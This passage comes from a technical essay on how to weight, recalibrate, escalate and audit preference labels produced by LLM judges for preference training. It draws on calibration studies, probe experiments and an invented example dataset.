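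The worst results came from 200 pieces of general prose that the judges had to check for false statements without any reference text. Jev was right 53.5 percent of the time with an average confidence of 0.91, GPT-4.1 mini 54.0 percent with 0.94, and GPT-5.4 56.0 percent with 0.96. Jev's error-detection score was 0.50. Its labels would have had an average weight of 0.82, but its accuracy justifies only 0.07. Wrong labels in the benchmark may explain part of the failure, since Li and colleagues found many when they rechecked a different part of it.

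Good calibration on ordinary pairs does not protect against bias. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight decision models, including Jev, by adding irrelevant cues to pairs. When they rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 percent. They measured calibration on the original pairs, without the cues, so good calibration couldn't have revealed this weakness. Most of the other cues mainly reversed verdicts the models were already unsure of, and confidence weights would limit the damage from those reversals. Some of the drop with emotional answers may be reasonable, because an angry or fearful tone can make an answer worse for the reader.

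In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a panel of judges decided whether evidence supported or refuted a claim, and could also decline to choose. It chose a side 28 times when it should have declined, and 24 of those verdicts had a confidence above 0.85. Their average confidence was 0.90, compared with 0.93 for correct verdicts, so no confidence threshold could remove the errors without also removing many correct verdicts. The panel was well calibrated on claims with a clear answer, but its confidence reflected how strongly it leaned to one side, not whether the evidence was mixed.

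### Recalibrating and capping the weights

One remedy for miscalibrated confidence is to compare it with trusted labels and correct it. Temperature scaling uses this comparison to choose a single number, the temperature, and divides the log-odds of every verdict by it. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

Li and colleagues fitted a temperature to Jev's verdicts on each of three tasks and got 0.65 for RewardBench, 2.15 for JudgeBench and 4.45 for HaluEval, which asks whether an answer fits the supplied evidence. These temperatures would change a reported confidence of 0.95 to 0.99, 0.80 and 0.66 respectively. But on new items, the correction improved the probabilities only for HaluEval. It made them worse for RewardBench and JudgeBench, where the temperatures were fitted on just 64 and 32 labelled pairs. A developer therefore needs a separate correction for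 each type of task, enough labels to fit it, and more labels to test it.

Recalibration also has to be repeated when a model changes, whether the weights come from the policy or from a judge trained on its outputs. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning gave Qwen3-4B well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. The DPO effect may differ in size on ordinary preference data, because two of the tasks used an empty string as the rejected answer.

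A correction based only on confidence can't separate the sound pairs from the biased ones in the invented dataset, since all 600 have a confidence of 0.95. Together they are right 85.8 percent of the time, so recalibration lowers every weight in both groups from 0.9 to 0.72. The table compares this with other treatments:

| Treatment | Wrong labels' share of the weight | Biased pairs' part of that share | Effective sample |
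|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 24.5% | 24% | 1,000 |
| Weight of 2p − 1 | 17.5% | 50% | 766 |
| Keep only pairs at 0.95 | 14.2% | 71% | 600 |
| Weight of 2p − 1, capped at 0.5 | 19.6% | 40% | 870 |
| Recalibrate all pairs together | 18.2% | 46% | 802 |
| Recalibrate by group and drop the biased pairs | 10.3% | 0% | 667 |

Filtering leaves fewer wrong labels than weighting, but the style bias causes nearly three quarters of the wrong labels that remain. Recalibrating by group works far better than the other methods if the developer knows which groups to separate. Separating pairs by task type alone may not be enough. The results on RM-Bench suggest also separating them by which answer is longer or more elaborate.

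A cap on label weights is useful when the developer suspects a bias but can't locate it. The cap limits how much any confident error can count and keeps the effective sample larger, but it also gives doubtful labels more relative influence. Afzali and colleagues' method, Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization, had discouraging results with two capped functions, but those functions also changed the weights below the cap, so the results don't isolate the cap's effect.

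### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can pay for a better label on an uncertain pair instead of giving the pair a low weight. The method in *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with a cheap judge and passes a comparison to a stronger one when confidence is too low. It guarantees a chosen rate of agreement with people on the comparisons it accepts. On a set of chatbot conversations where GPT-4 almost never reached 80 percent agreement, the method guaranteed more than 80 percent while giving a verdict on almost 80 percent of the comparisons.

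Li and colleagues tested the same idea with Jev as the cheap judge and GPT-6 as the strong one. They set the threshold at 0.9 in advance and ran the combination on 1,610 new pairs. It escalated 31.5 percent of the pairs to GPT-6, including 85 percent of those Jev got wrong. The combination was right 93.4 percent of the time, compared with 92.5 percent for GPT-6 alone, at 41 percent of GPT-6's cost. It could beat GPT-6 because Jev was right on some unescalated pairs that GPT-6 would have got wrong.

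The savings shrink on harder material. In a live test on 570 pairs from two other sets, Jev alone was right 76.1 percent of the time. The combination matched GPT-6's 90.2 percent, but it escalated 74 percent of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. Thresholds also transfer badly. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the strong judge, a threshold of 0.7 looked safe on 96 labelled pairs but lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench.

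About 100 labels can be enough to choose a threshold if the developer is cautious. When Li and colleagues accepted any threshold whose measured loss was within two points, the true loss exceeded two points in 40 to 50 percent of repeated trials. When they instead required a pessimistic estimate of the loss to be within two points, this fell to about 5 percent. They did not train a model on the resulting labels, so it is still unknown how much escalation improves a policy.

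Escalation misses confident errors because it sends only uncertain pairs to a stronger judge. If that judge relabels the 400 uncertain pairs in the invented dataset with 90 percent accuracy, the total number of wrong labels falls from 245 to 125. All 60 errors in the biased pairs remain, and they now make up almost half of the total. A guarantee of average accuracy wouldn't expose them. The 600 confident labels are right 85.8 percent of the time, so they would meet an 80 percent requirement even though the labels on the biased pairs are right only 40 percent of the time.

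A stronger judge might not correct a weaker judge's confident errors even if it reviewed them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of human ratings and checked how three other language models judged the same cases. The models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated it 94.8 percent of the time. Combining Jev with the three cheaper models improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the threshold.

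Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. Where several people had rated each item, the raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 items that Jev got confidently wrong. Li and colleagues' results look more favourable, since GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors on JudgeBench, but the two studies' results are similar for the most confident verdicts. On the 2,332 items where Jev's confidence was 1, Jev and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two. Jev was wrong on about 50 of the 2,332 items, so GPT-6 would have corrected almost none of those errors, although some of them are probably due to wrong benchmark labels.

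### Reading a judge's activations

A language model used as a judge may contain better information about the right label than you can tell from its verdict. As the model processes text, each layer computes numbers called activations. A developer can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the right label from these activations without changing the judge.

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained probes on 50 open models used as judges. On LLMBar, a benchmark where the worse answer looks better on the surface, the judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6 percent of the time, and the probes agreed 84.6 percent of the time. The judges' margins on this benchmark were worse than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, so weighting labels by margin would have favoured the wrong labels.

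Much of the probes' success on LLMBar came from learning that shorter answers tend to win. Always picking the shorter answer scores 79.9 percent. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6 percent, compared with 50.7 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels. So the activations did contain some information about quality that the verdicts lacked, but less than one would infer from the probes' original score.

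They also compared probes with other uses of 256 human labels, across six judges and four benchmarks. Average accuracy was 56.8 percent for plain verdicts, 60.0 percent after averaging both orders, 61.7 percent with a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position, and 68.2 percent with a probe. The probe led by 17 to 21 points on the two benchmarks where surface features predicted the label, and by about zero on the other two.

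Probe labels also worked better in DPO. The table shows how accurately the trained policies matched human labels on held-out pairs:

| Benchmark and policy size | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, 1.5 billion parameters | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar, 3 billion | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2, 1.5 billion | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2, 3 billion | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

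The LLMBar tests had only 80 pairs. These came from the same benchmark as the training pairs, so a policy could also score well by learning to prefer short answers.

A probe is likely to help where length alone predicts the human label well. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a classifier to make this prediction, and its accuracy closely tracked the probe's gain across eight benchmarks. They suggest using a probe when the classifier's accuracy is above roughly 75 percent. Probes gave no benefit on two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. The method also requires access to the judge's activations, which rules out most commercial models.

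Probes also assign high confidence to some wrong labels. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained probes on 500 labelled pairs and used them to label 50,000 more. Keeping only high-confidence labels barely raised precision, so they kept every pair. They read through the most confident errors and found no consistent pattern that a filter could have used to catch them.

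DPO handled these noisy labels poorly. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a small model trained on probe labels beat one trained on 50,000 original labels in 17 percent of comparisons and lost in 63 percent. Giving every pair the same soft label of 0.75 raised wins to 25 percent and cut losses to 40 percent. Ties rose from 20 to 35 percent, so part of the improvement came from the two models' answers becoming harder to tell apart. Using one soft label makes sense here because the probe's confidence contained little information about which labels were wrong.

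### Learning the weights

Fixed formulas such as 2p − 1 assume a particular relation between confidence and accuracy. Qu and colleagues instead train a small network to set each pair's weight. Its inputs are the policy's margin for the pair and the sum of the two answers' implied rewards. The network needs no trusted labels, because it learns from whether the policy is consistent:

1. Make a trial update of the policy with the current weights.
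2. Translate some prompts into Chinese and back into English, which changes the wording but should preserve the meaning.
3. Check whether the updated policy prefers the same answers for the reworded prompts, using only pairs where its preference is at least 60 percent.
4. Adjust the weight network to improve that consistency, then make the real update with the new weights.

Qu and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B after randomly reversing 20 to 40 percent of the labels. The last two columns of the table show the win rate minus the loss rate against ordinary DPO, in percentage points, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The fixed weight was σ(d), where *d* is the policy margin.

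| Task | Labels reversed | Average weight, correct labels | Average weight, reversed labels | Learned weights | Fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 47.6 | 44.3 |
| Summaries | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Summaries | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 49.5 | 36.5 |
| Conversations | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 44.9 | 45.0 |
| Conversations | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 60.8 | 49.4 |
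| Conversations | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 24.0 | 20.0 |

Learned weights did clearly better than the fixed formula in two of the six cases, slightly better in two, and about the same in the other two. As more labels were reversed, the weights became less useful for telling reversed labels from correct ones. With 40 percent of conversation labels reversed, the average weights for correct and reversed labels differed by just 0.02, yet the policy still beat ordinary DPO. As with Luo and colleagues' Reliability-Weighted DPO, some of the benefit probably has little to do with finding wrong labels.

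Random reversals are an easy test for this method. A policy that has learned to prefer an assured tone will usually prefer it however the prompt is worded, so it will pass the consistency check and the network will get no signal to lower the weight. Qu and colleagues also trained the weight network on correct labels instead of consistency and got similar results. But the training labels still had only random errors, so that comparison doesn't show whether trusted labels would help against a shared bias.

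### Auditing confident pairs at random

Trusted labels can reveal a bias in the checkers' confident labels only if some of them cover those pairs. A developer with a small budget will naturally spend it on uncertain pairs, where a new label is most likely to change the answer. In the invented dataset, none of the uncertain pairs are biased. The checkers' labels for them would be right 60 percent of the time, matching the reported confidence, so the checkers would look well calibrated.

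Suppose the developer instead draws 100 of the 600 confident pairs at random and has people label them. A confidence of 0.95 implies about five errors, but the people will find about 14, ten of them in the biased group. Because the pairs were drawn at random, and not picked for looking suspicious, the developer can estimate that the unchecked confident pairs also have an error rate of 14 percent, within a margin of about seven points.

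The developer can then sort the audited pairs by features such as length, tone and task. About 17 will come from the biased group and contain ten errors, compared with four among the other 83. Seventeen pairs are too few to set an accurate weight but enough to justify dropping the group or collecting more labels for it. If the errors have no visible pattern, as Galatolo and Beloucif found with their probes, the developer can still use the audit to work out how far to lower the weights of all confident pairs.

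People or exact checks should do the audit. Other language models often repeated Jev's most confident errors, so another model would probably approve many of the wrong labels that the audit is meant to catch. The developer also needs to repeat the audit during training, because a policy that has learned the favoured style will write more answers in it. The biased group then grows, and the first audit's error rate becomes an underestimate.
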